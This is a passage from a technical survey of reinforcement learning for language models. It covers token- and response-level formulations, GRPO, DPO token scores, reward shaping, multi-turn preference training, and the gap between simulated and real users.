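The two methods in the first two columns are nearly tied on GSM8K but sometimes differ by more elsewhere. GRPO leads by 5.5 points on Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. It trails by 15 points on MATH-500, where it left the Llama model worse than before training (40.8). Training on wrong answers alone worked on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown.

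One can accept these results and still argue that the fine-tuning could just as well be called reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised learning imitates good examples, whereas this method also makes the model's own wrong answers less likely, which makes it a policy gradient with rewards of +1 and −1.

The reduction to a bandit also applies to many problems besides text generation. If a robot always starts at the entrance of a maze and its moves never fail, one can treat each complete route as a single option. The maze is still worth modelling step by step, because what the robot learns about one corridor applies to every route through it. Modelling text token by token has the same benefit only if an algorithm can learn something about a partial response that helps with other responses.

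GRPO gives every token equal credit, but the MDP doesn't require that. A token-level critic can give different tokens different credit. Samineni and colleagues tested PPO, which has such a critic, and it scored 91.8% with Qwen3-8B, no better than the other methods. This supports their view for school arithmetic. Their argument also requires each action to determine the next state, so it does not cover conversations with several turns.

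Their explanation of growing response length is more convincing, although the cause is narrower than they suggest. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by its length, so it penalises a long wrong answer less per token than a short one. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, one with 100 tokens receives −0.01 per token and one with 1,000 tokens receives −0.001. On Countdown, wrong answers became much longer under GRPO and under fine-tuning on right and wrong answers together, but not under fine-tuning on right answers alone. Neither of the exact gradients above divides by length, so the problem comes from GRPO's formula, not from the token-level MDP.

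### Token ratios as an approximation

Most large training runs still work token by token, even when only the final response earns a reward. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) from Alibaba's Qwen team explain when this is justified in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*.

The difficulty is that the model that wrote the responses is never quite the model in training. One program generates text quickly and another computes gradients, and they give slightly different probabilities for the same token. The gap widens when developers make several updates from one batch. To correct for it, an algorithm can weight each response by its probability under the current model $\pi$ divided by its probability under the model $\mu$ that wrote it. If the ratio for token $t$ is $1 + \delta_t$, the weight for the response is:

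$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \prod_t (1+\delta_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

The exact product varies too much to use in training. The sum on the right has the same gradient as the usual token-level objective, in which each token carries its own ratio and the full response reward. The token-level objective is therefore a first-order approximation to the response-level one, accurate only when all the $\delta_t$ are small. For a 200-token response, if every token has a ratio of 1.0001, the product is 1.0202 and the approximation gives 1.02. If every ratio is 1.01, the product is 7.3 and the approximation gives 3.

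The Qwen team tested this on a model with 30 billion parameters, using 4,096 maths problems for training and 90 competition problems for evaluation. With one update per batch, the basic policy gradient with token ratios was the most stable and scored highest. Dividing by length lowered the score. Without the correction for differences between the two programs, training soon collapsed. With several updates per batch, training also needed clipping and a technique that kept the same parts of the network active for each token. These results are compatible with the finding that clipping was unnecessary in RLHF, where the model changed slowly from one update to the next.

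Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, show that for responses of up to $T$ tokens, the token-level estimate can overstate the true improvement by at most $2\xi T(T-1)D^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value and $D$ is the most probability that the update moves between tokens at any one state. With $\xi = 1$ and $D = 0.001$, this bound is about 0.08 for 200 tokens but about 200 for 10,000 tokens, which is too large to guarantee anything. They also derive a bound based on the average change, which is tighter for long responses.

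Qi and colleagues also show that clipping works poorly with a large vocabulary. Suppose an update raises a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio of new to old probability is 100, so PPO clips the update, although it moves less than 1% of the total probability. If a common token falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO allows the update, although it moves 19% of the total probability. They replaced the ratio test with a direct estimate of how much probability moves, and their method beat GRPO on competition maths.

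Both papers assign the reward to the whole response and use the tokens to make the gradient computable. Zheng and colleagues do not use critics, because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable ones at scale.

### The case for rewards on tokens

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, argue that the bandit formulation discards useful information. They imagine a learner searching for the response to which an expert language model $\pi^*$ assigns the highest probability. When the learner submits a response $y$ of $H$ tokens, response-level rewards give it only $\log \pi^*(y \mid x)$, whereas token-level rewards give it the log-probability of each token.

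Suppose the vocabulary has $A$ tokens, responses are $H$ tokens long, and the best response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$. A learner with response-level rewards may have to try all $A^H$ responses, while one with token-level rewards needs at most $A^{\min\{\xi+1,\,H\}}$ trials. Log-probabilities are never positive, so a response's running total never rises. Once the total drops below the level the best response must reach, the learner can discard every response with the same opening. For $A = 100{,}000$, $H = 200$ and $\xi = 2$, the upper bound on trials falls from $10^{1000}$ to $10^{15}$.

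The proof is sound, but it compares two kinds of feedback, and the richer kind gives the learner the token rewards directly. People who compare two responses to a question don't provide token rewards, so a developer who wants them has to infer them from the comparisons.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) offers a way. It trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. Its starting point is the exact RLHF solution, rearranged to give the reward:

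$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over all possible responses, which is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO can therefore adjust the language model directly until the log-ratios predict people's choices.

This derivation treats the response as one action. Rafailov and colleagues repeat it for tokens. With the drift penalty included in the values, the best token-level policy is:

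$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

A language model already computes a score for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities with the same exponential formula. One can therefore read the scores as $Q^*$, the best achievable total of future reward after each token. In the token-level MDP, each such function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so every language model is optimal for some reward. This is true even of a badly trained model, so the result doesn't show whether people would endorse that reward. Only the comparisons used in training connect the reward to people's preferences.

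Combining these formulas with Bellman's equation gives a score for each token:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

Rafailov and colleagues examined token scores in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, someone asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and was offered 38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed the summary to say that the offer was 250,000 for a management position. The token scores changed at both errors and barely changed elsewhere, although the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. The researchers present this illustrative example as an encouraging sign that needs larger studies.

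Zhong and colleagues used the same scores in a training method called Reinforced Token Optimization. They first train a model with DPO, then use its token scores as rewards for PPO, adding a conventional whole-response reward at the last token. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won 27.0% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of conversational ability, after an adjustment for length, compared with 19.5% for PPO and 17.4% for DPO. The method matched PPO's performance with about an eighth of the data.

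They then moved the same rewards to different places. The score was 27.0% with rewards on every token, 23.8% with each sentence's rewards collected at its end, and 21.1% with all the rewards on the last token. The total reward for any given response was the same in all three cases, so the scores differed only because of where the rewards were placed.

In another test, Zhong and colleagues subtracted the DPO total at the last token, so that each response's total reward exactly matched the one from the conventional reward model. The score was 27.5%. They conclude that the token scores help mainly by spreading the reward out rather than by changing which responses are best.

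This is the best evidence for treating tokens as actions in RLHF. It is consistent with the gradient equivalence because PPO uses a critic, which can learn faster from rewards that arrive early. It remains uncertain whether the token scores measure anything about people's preferences.

### What comparisons of whole responses cannot reveal

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one can change the rewards in an MDP in a certain way without changing the best policy. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and set:

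$$r'(s_t, a_t) = r(s_t, a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When the new rewards are added up over a response, the intermediate potentials cancel. If finished responses have a potential of zero, the total changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The starting state $s_0$ is the prompt, so the totals for two responses to the same prompt change by the same amount. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

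Suppose a user mentions insulin and asks about a two-day fast. The response "You should not fast" should receive a total reward of 2, and "You should not worry" a total of −1. For simplicity, each word is one token, and the fourth word ends the response. The prompt has a potential of 1, and the partial responses "You", "You should" and "You should not" have potentials of 5, −1 and 4.

| Token | Original reward | Change in potential | New reward |
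|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 4 |
| should | 0 | −1 − 5 = −6 | −6 |
| not | 0 | 4 − (−1) = 5 | 5 |
| fast | 2 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −2 |
| **Total for "You should not fast"** | **2** | **−1** | **1** |
| worry, in place of "fast" | −1 | 0 − 4 = −4 | −5 |
| **Total for "You should not worry"** | **−1** | **−1** | **−2** |

The two totals differ by 3 before and after the change, so both sets of rewards imply that people will choose "You should not fast" 95% of the time. The original rewards assign all the points to the word "fast", while the new ones assign −2 to "fast" and 5 to "not". No number of comparisons between complete responses to this prompt could show which set is right.

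In the token-level MDP, any two reward functions that make the same predictions for all pairs of responses to a prompt are related in the way the table shows. The totals they assign to those responses can differ only by a constant. Each partial response has exactly one history, so summing the differences between the two functions along that history gives the potential, up to a constant.

Token rewards therefore cannot be determined from the usual data. This does little harm in training, because all the candidate rewards have the same best policy. It matters if a developer uses the rewards for something else, such as stopping a response when its running total becomes negative. Under the original rewards, the running totals for "You should not fast" are 0, 0, 0 and 2. Under the new rewards they are 4, −2, 3 and 1, so the system would cut off good advice after "You should".

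A token's advantage, its $Q$-value minus the value of the state, does not have this ambiguity. Adding a potential lowers both values by $\Phi(s)$, so the difference stays the same. This explains how DPO scores can single out a wrong salary, because at the optimum they are a kind of advantage. They measure how much a token raises or lowers the expected result, given how the model is likely to continue.

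### A token's worth depends on what follows

The value of writing a word depends on how the model continues after it. Suppose that after "You should", the model writes "not" half the time and otherwise gives answers worth 0 on average. If it follows "You should not" with "fast" 90% of the time and "worry" 10% of the time, "You should not" is worth $0.9 \times 2 + 0.1 \times (-1) = 1.7$. "You should" is worth half as much, 0.85, so writing "not" raises the expected result by 0.85. If the model instead writes "worry" 90% of the time and "fast" 10% of the time, "You should not" is worth −0.7, and writing "not" lowers the expected result by 0.35.

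So the value of "not" can change during training, even for one prompt and one reward, because the model changes how it tends to continue after that word. A critic's estimates have to change too. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) uses a critic that is also given other responses to the same prompt, along with their rewards. These examples show what earns a reward and how the current model tends to continue, and they make the critic much more accurate than one given only the partial response.

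A developer can also measure the value of a response's opening directly by completing it many times. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut off 1,000 pairs of better and worse responses at various points, had a language model finish each one, and scored the results with a reward model. The difference in quality appeared early and then grew more and more slowly. DPO gives every token equal weight, so a long ending can outweigh an important beginning.

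They therefore cut both responses in each pair to the length of the shorter one before training. With a model based on Mistral 7B, this raised DPO's length-adjusted score on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9% to 24.7%. The benefit was less consistent for a stronger Llama model, whose score on that test rose from 65.9% to 70.4% but whose score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 36.3% to 29.1%. Early tokens matter more on average, but in the fasting example the fourth word is decisive. A developer can't use an average over many prompts to find the decisive word in a particular answer.

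Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, doubt that tokens are the right unit. People judge whether a claim is correct or a refusal appropriate, and a single token often has no meaning of its own. Chen and colleagues call it "ill-posed" to derive token rewards directly from one score for a response. Their method first divides the score among the sentences, based on how the reward model's score changes when each sentence is replaced with alternatives. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits.

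They trained a nine-billion-parameter model on dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness. Redistributing credit among tokens alone gave a higher final reward than dividing it among sentences alone, but made the start of training less stable, especially at high learning rates. Doing both gave the highest reward. Zhong and colleagues also found that finer rewards improved the final model. The results differ on risk, since Chen and colleagues found that dividing noisy human preferences too finely can amplify the noise.

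### What a reward on transcripts can express

In 2021 David Abel and colleagues proved that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a text contains the same word in two sentences and may use either British or American spelling, provided it is consistent. If the state is only the current sentence, each spelling earns a fixed reward in each place. The two consistent texts then have the same combined reward as the two inconsistent ones, because both sums contain the same four rewards. The consistent texts therefore can't both score higher than both inconsistent ones. Using the whole transcript as the state solves this, because the reward for the last token can then depend on everything before it, including the earlier spelling. Such a reward can express any ranking of finished transcripts up to a given length.

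But this works only because the state contains everything. The claim that some reward fits people's rankings of transcripts then rules nothing out, just as the Markov property rules nothing out when the state is the full history. Nor does it make the reward easier to learn. The reward could in principle be a separate number for each of $10^{1000}$ responses, so a reward model still has to generalise from similar texts. Some requirements also can't be captured this way because they concern more than one transcript. Suppose either of two answers to a question is acceptable, but the assistant must give the same one to everybody who asks. A reward computed from one conversation at a time cannot express that rule, because each answer is fine on its own.

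## Conversations of several turns and the user as environment

The bandit model assumes that nothing relevant happens after a response. In a longer conversation, the user replies in a way that is random but depends on what the assistant wrote, and the reply changes what the assistant can usefully do next. A response can therefore look good by itself and still lead to a bad conversation.

### The value of one response among several

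Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, apply the turn-level MDP to a conversation of $H$ turns. They write $s_h$ for the transcript at turn $h$, $y_h$ for the assistant's response and $T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$ for the probability distribution of the user's next message. A reward model scores the complete conversation $s_{H+1}$. The turn-level value of a response is the expected final score if the assistant gives that response now and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards:

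$$Q_h^\pi(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}_{T,\pi}\big[r(s_{H+1}) \mid s_h, y_h\big]$$

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a seller who opens with too high a price, which may look like a mistake at that turn but be part of a good strategy. Suppose an assistant is selling a car, and its reward is the sale price, or zero if there is no sale. If it asks $12,000, 30% of buyers leave and the rest bargain it down to $10,500, so the high opening is worth $7,350 on average. If it asks $10,000, 10% leave and the rest pay $9,000, so the low opening is worth $8,100. If the assistant then learns to bargain better after a high opening and settles at $11,800, the high opening is worth $8,260 and becomes the better choice, although neither the opening nor the buyers have changed.

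Random replies also break a result about direct preference optimisation (DPO). Within a single response, a DPO-trained model's log-ratios add up to the reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. Gao and colleagues point out that the derivation needs deterministic transitions. With a user in the conversation, the sum becomes:

$$r(s_{H+1}) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} + V^*(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \big(V^*(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}[V^*(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, y_h]\big)$$

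The last sum measures how much better the user's replies were than expected. Standard DPO has no such term, so if one of two conversations went well because the buyer happened to be generous, DPO credits the assistant's wording.

### Training on another model's conversations

The simplest way to use a dataset of long conversations is to treat everything before the last response as the prompt and train the model to write only the last response. This creates covariate shift, a difference between a model's inputs in training and in use. The earlier responses in the dataset came from another model, but in use the trained model writes them itself.

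In the fasting conversation, the other model may have asked about medication, so the training transcript already mentions insulin. Training then teaches the model to respond well to a user who has mentioned insulin, but not to ask the question that brought it up. Low error on the dataset's transcripts is therefore weak evidence of low error on the transcripts the model will produce.

### REFUEL step by step

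Gao and colleagues address the shift with a method called REFUEL, which trains a model on conversations it has conducted itself. It produces each training example in four steps:

1. The current model $\pi_t$ talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn $h$.
2. The model writes two independent responses, $y$ and $y'$, to the same transcript $s$.
3. The model and the simulated user continue each version to the end.
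4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.

The expected scores of the conversations that continue from $y$ and $y'$ are $Q^{\pi_t}(s,y)$ and $Q^{\pi_t}(s,y')$, by the definition of $Q$. The difference between the scores is therefore an unbiased estimate of the difference in value between the two responses. Both conversations share everything before turn $h$, so an easy user or a good start doesn't favor either response.

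In the car sale, with the better bargaining, the true difference between the openings is $160. One pair of conversations might favour the high price by $2,800, and another might go against it by $9,000 because the buyer left. The standard deviation of a single difference is about $6,000, so the estimates are very noisy even though they are unbiased, and training has to average over many pairs.

To turn these differences into a better policy, REFUEL uses the same exponential solution as RLHF. With a penalty for moving away from $\pi_t$, the best new policy is proportional to $\pi_t(y \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t}(s,y)}$, where $\eta$ controls the size of the step. As in DPO, the sum over all possible responses cancels in a comparison of two responses, so REFUEL can fit the new policy by minimising a squared error:

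$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{\eta}\Big[\ln\tfrac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)} - \ln\tfrac{\pi(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\Big] - \big[r(s_{H+1}) - r(s'_{H+1})\big]\Big)^2$$

The best prediction under squared error is the average of the target, so the noise cancels with enough data. The method needs no separate critic.

Gao and colleagues also prove that REFUEL can match any policy that its training data cover. The guarantee depends on the largest ratio of the other policy's probability for a transcript or response to the training policy's. The ratios of individual tokens multiply, so this ratio can be enormous for long texts. The practical case for REFUEL therefore rests on experiments.

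In the main experiment, a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters was the assistant and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion simulated the user. Conversations began with prompts from UltraInteract, a collection of reasoning tasks, and lasted up to five turns. GPT-4 compared each trained model's conversations with the untrained assistant's on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won. The models in the first three rows were trained with REBEL, a single-response method that REFUEL builds on.

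| Training | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last turn only, after dataset transcripts | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Last turn only, after the model's own transcripts | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, after dataset transcripts | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Any turn, after the model's own transcripts (REFUEL, second round) | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
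| Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, for comparison | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

Training on the model's own transcripts added about 2.5 points on average, as did training on every turn, and together they added about five. REFUEL trailed the simplest method at turn 1 but led it by seven points or more from turn 3 onwards, as one would expect if covariate shift grows during a conversation. REFUEL also beat the much larger Llama model by 4.2 points at turn 4 and 3.2 at turn 5, but the standard error of such a difference is about three points with 500 comparisons, and the larger model did better on average.

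A further experiment took the user's messages from datasets and fixed them in advance, so the assistant's responses could not affect them. REFUEL still won 79.6% of comparisons on UltraInteract, compared with 73.4% for last-turn training on the model's own transcripts and 70.4% for last-turn training on the dataset's transcripts. Some of REFUEL's benefit therefore comes from training the model to continue from its own earlier responses, whether or not the user reacts to them.

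### Comparing whole conversations

REFUEL assumes that a reward model can score each conversation. Shani and colleagues instead ask a judge which of two complete conversations is better. They argue that raters can't reliably compare responses in the middle of a conversation, because the quality of a response depends on what the user and assistant do next.

They also drop the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single score explains every preference. Suppose a judge prefers lively lessons to thorough ones, thorough lessons to brief ones, and brief lessons to lively ones, each with 70% probability. No set of scores can produce this cycle. Shani and colleagues therefore look for a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent $\pi'$:

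$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, and such a policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. In the example, the equilibrium policy chooses each kind of lesson a third of the time. Their algorithm, multi-turn preference optimisation (MTPO), finds the equilibrium by having a policy compete against itself, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The value of a response is the probability that the finished conversation is preferred to one the opponent conducts from the beginning, minus future drift penalties. With exact values, MTPO provably converges to the equilibrium of this penalised game.

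To test the method, Shani and colleagues built a task called Education Dialogue. A teacher model explains a topic to a student model that prefers a certain way of learning, such as lectures, discussion or hands-on work. The teacher does not know the preference at the start. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original dialogues and judged which lessons were better.

The single-turn baselines compared two responses at the same turn. In one version, the judge estimated each response's effect on the rest of the lesson. In another, it saw both lessons continued to the end. When a smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, judged the results, MTPO won 60.8% of comparisons against the first baseline and 60.4% against the second. Showing the judge finished lessons was evidently not enough for the baseline to match MTPO. Shani and colleagues suggest that such comparisons become outdated as the teacher's later behaviour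 changes.

Gemini Ultra then judged 1,000 lessons per pair of methods, including a variant of MTPO that mixes the current policy with the starting model.

| Comparison | 770-million-parameter teacher | 3-billion-parameter teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO variant against single-turn RLHF | 72.3% | 95.1% |
| MTPO variant against multi-turn RLHF | 71.2% | 86.1% |

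For the smaller teacher, looking beyond one turn helped only slightly, and most of the gain came from replacing scores with direct comparisons. Both changes helped the larger teacher. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the preferences used in training, so the table shows how well each method learned that model's preferences about lessons, not whether a human student would learn more.

### Multi-turn training with single-turn tools

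*SeeUPO* identifies a problem with using GRPO in longer conversations. GRPO gives every turn the same credit, just as it gives every token the same credit. Suppose a group's average reward is 0.5, but a good first turn has raised the expected reward to 0.8. A poor second response that lowers it to 0.7 still gets positive credit, because 0.7 is above the group's average. This error averages out in a plain policy gradient, but clipping prevents that.

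*SeeUPO* instead updates the last turn first and works backwards, so each earlier turn is trained to fit later turns that have already improved. On two tool-use benchmarks, a 14-billion-parameter model trained this way succeeded in 60.8% of attempts on average, a relative gain of 43% to 55% over older algorithms. Its environments were software, so these results don't show how well the method works with people.

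*Iterative Policy Optimization* turns the multi-turn problem into a series of single-turn ones. A developer deploys the current policy $\pi$, records complete conversations and fits a model of $Q^\pi$ to the rewards that followed each response. Ordinary GRPO then trains single responses, with $Q^\pi$ as the reward model. The justification is a classical theorem:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}[Q^\pi(s,a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[Q^\pi(s,a)] \text{ for every } s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V^{\pi'}(s) \ge V^\pi(s) \text{ for every } s$$

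If the assistant uses the new policy $\pi'$ for one turn and the old one afterwards, the expected reward does not fall. Using $\pi'$ for the next turn as well does not lower it, and the same argument applies to each later turn. So the single-turn optimiser is adequate as long as its reward includes future reward. In practice the estimate of $Q^\pi$ is reliable only for responses similar to those in the logs, so the method collects new conversations after each round.

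The experiments used six negotiation tasks, with 400 conversations in each of four rounds. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model played both sides. The method scored highest in five tasks, but its lead over turn-by-turn GRPO, which treats each turn separately, varied widely. It scored 0.70 against 0.58 when dividing a pool of items and 0.65 against 0.55 when negotiating over a joint project. The scores were 0.55 and 0.54 when selling second-hand goods, and turn-by-turn GRPO led by 0.46 to 0.45 when dividing camping supplies.

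### A simulator in place of the user

All the training described so far used software, a language model or prewritten messages in place of a live user. REFUEL has to use a simulator because it returns to turn $h$ and tries a different response. A program can give a language model the same transcript twice, but a person who has read one response cannot react to another as if they had not seen the first. Chat logs rarely show how a user would have replied to a different response, because they record only the reply to the response the assistant sent, and long transcripts almost never recur.

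The turn-level MDP is therefore well defined, but developers cannot fully estimate its transition probabilities from ordinary logs. They can run randomised trials, assume that similar transcripts lead to similar replies, or build a user simulator, usually a language model instructed to play a person with a goal.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 people. Both groups played airline and retail customers in the same 165 tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of turns, while GPT-4o, one of the simulators, did so in 1.0%. People wrote polite messages in 15.3% of turns and GPT-4o in 49.0%. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once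 and rarely complained about mistakes.

The benchmark's reward, which checks whether the database ends up in the expected state, often differed from human judgments. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partly successful. Improving the transitions alone would not correct training on that reward.

The gap also appears outside customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) finds large differences between real users and 24 simulators in coding and writing tasks. Combining simulators with complementary behaviour reduced the gap somewhat. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains simulators on 13 categories of realistic behaviour, making them more likely to show the right behaviour at the right point. They still followed instructions in nearly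 all neutral test scenarios, so the training had not made them difficult in every conversation.

Training with a less helpful simulated user does not necessarily produce a better assistant. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes tool-using agents trained with "weak" users, who leave out information. On one benchmark, these agents' performance dropped less when a weak user replaced a strong one, but only because they had performed worse with the strong user.

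### Whether the gains reach real people

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of a three-billion-parameter assistant, changing only the user simulator. One simulator was a language model told to role-play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models.

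In the human study, 283 people worked on a blog post, a story or a personal statement for at least five turns. At each turn they saw responses from two assistants and chose one. The assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the untrained assistant and 57.3% with the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator.

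This failure did not show in the rewards during training. The role-play-trained assistant scored 88.5 out of 100 with its own training partner, up from 68.5 before training, but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned simulator. The other assistant scored 88.7 and 82.5 with the same two partners. Role-playing models react in predictable ways, so an assistant can learn to do well with them without learning to handle the more varied replies of real users.

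Using a larger model significantly improved the fine-tuned simulator but not the role-playing one. But Zhou and colleagues found that simulators specialised in imitating people, including one fine-tuned on WildChat, resembled the study's human customers less than the best general models did. They attribute this to the specialised models' difficulty with complex task instructions. A simulator that learned from open-ended chats may therefore be a poor substitute for a customer with a detailed booking problem. Even in open-ended chat, its predictions may get worse as training changes the assistant, because it learned from how people answered older ChatGPT models.

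Imperfect simulators can still be useful. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), training with simulated users carried over to human participants. People answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a pattern the simulator's simple model of impatience did not cover. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can effectively and cheaply replace people in evaluation. In *UserRL* (2025), models tended to do better with five real users than with simulated ones, partly because the people gave subtle hints despite instructions not to leak answers. All five were doctoral students in computer science, so they may have been unusually good partners for a language model.

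*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) shows how little one can learn from a small set of real conversations. Seven students talked to a coach that could search the web, send email and run code on data from their wearable devices, and they rated 280 responses. Ozolcer and Bae then estimated how well other policies would have done. They weighted each logged turn by the probability that the other policy would make the coach's choice, divided by the probability that the original policy would make it.

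This method treats each turn as a bandit problem and is not presented as a measure of a policy's long-term value. Evaluating whole conversations would require multiplying the weights of their turns. Suppose the original coach used a tool in half of its turns, at random, and the new policy always uses one. On average, only one ten-turn conversation in 1,024 would match the new policy, and it would get a weight of 1,024. A few hundred turns are too few for such an estimate.

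Always using tools had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304 compared with 0.044 for never using them. But for users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, it lowered both satisfaction and the measure of tool success and engagement. These subgroup results are fragile because seven people were divided among four groups. The average is also fragile, because before weighting by literacy, always using tools was slightly worse than never using them on both measures.

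Ozolcer and Bae also ran a simulation in which the coach got a small bonus for learning about the user in the first two turns. Goal success rose from 93.5% to 97.0%. They did not test this gain on real users or train a full reinforcement-learning policy. The coach's reported accuracy in identifying the user's type was about 5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four types, so the gain probably did not come from knowing the user better.

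### The case for training one response at a time

Given these problems, a developer might avoid simulators and train the model to write single responses to real transcripts. The model still sees the full conversation so far, and every user message in it came from a person. But another model wrote the earlier responses, so covariate shift remains. Simulator training has the opposite mismatch, because the model writes the earlier responses itself but an artificial user writes the replies.

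The best evidence for the single-response approach comes from Suh and colleagues, who trained an assistant this way with the same judges and algorithm. They tested it on WildBench, where each assistant writes only the last response in 1,024 difficult conversations from real users. It beat the untrained assistant 67.9% of the time and the three assistants trained with role-playing simulators between 57.3% and 63.0% of the time. It tied with the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of the time. Single-turn training on real transcripts can therefore be better than multi-turn training with a poor simulator.

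Suh and colleagues point out that WildBench suits this method because it tests one response to a fixed transcript, exactly as in training. It can't measure whether an earlier response made the rest of the conversation go better. In complete simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher with all five test simulators, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. These margins are small, and one of the five was the simulator used in its training. Suh and colleagues did not include the single-turn assistant in their human study, so the most useful comparison is missing.

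The answer probably depends on the task. In mathematics and coding, Suh and colleagues found no significant difference between assistants trained with the role-playing and fine-tuned simulators. The largest differences were in creative writing, role-play and editing, where users often revise what they want. *Iterative Policy Optimization* proposes repeatedly deploying an assistant and training it on its own logs, which would remove both mismatches. Each new version would also learn from its mistakes with real users.

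## User intent that the system cannot see

Both simulated and real users have goals that the assistant cannot see. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) includes such hidden facts in the model. It has the states, actions, transitions and rewards of an MDP, but the agent never sees the state. After each action $a$, the agent receives an observation $o$ with probability $Z(o \mid s', a)$, where $s'$ is the new state. In a conversation, the observation is the user's next message, and the hidden part of the state might be what the user wants or which medicines they take.

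Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought methods for solving such problems from operations research into artificial intelligence. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which gives a probability to each possible state, and updates it after every observation:

$$b'(s') = \frac{Z(o \mid s', a) \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{P(o \mid b, a)}$$

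The sum predicts how the state may have changed. Multiplying by $Z$ then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

A belief contains everything from the history that helps to predict what comes next, so it is a Markov state. An agent can therefore treat a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs:

$$V^*(b) = \max_a \Big[\sum_s b(s)\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V^*(b')\Big]$$

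An agent that keeps a belief instead of a transcript can discard messages that don't change the belief. "Hello" leaves the belief about insulin unchanged, while "I inject before meals" changes it a lot. But the belief is correct only if the transition and observation probabilities are, so this model can be wrong about the world in a way that the full-transcript model cannot.

### Why belief tracking needed a list of goals

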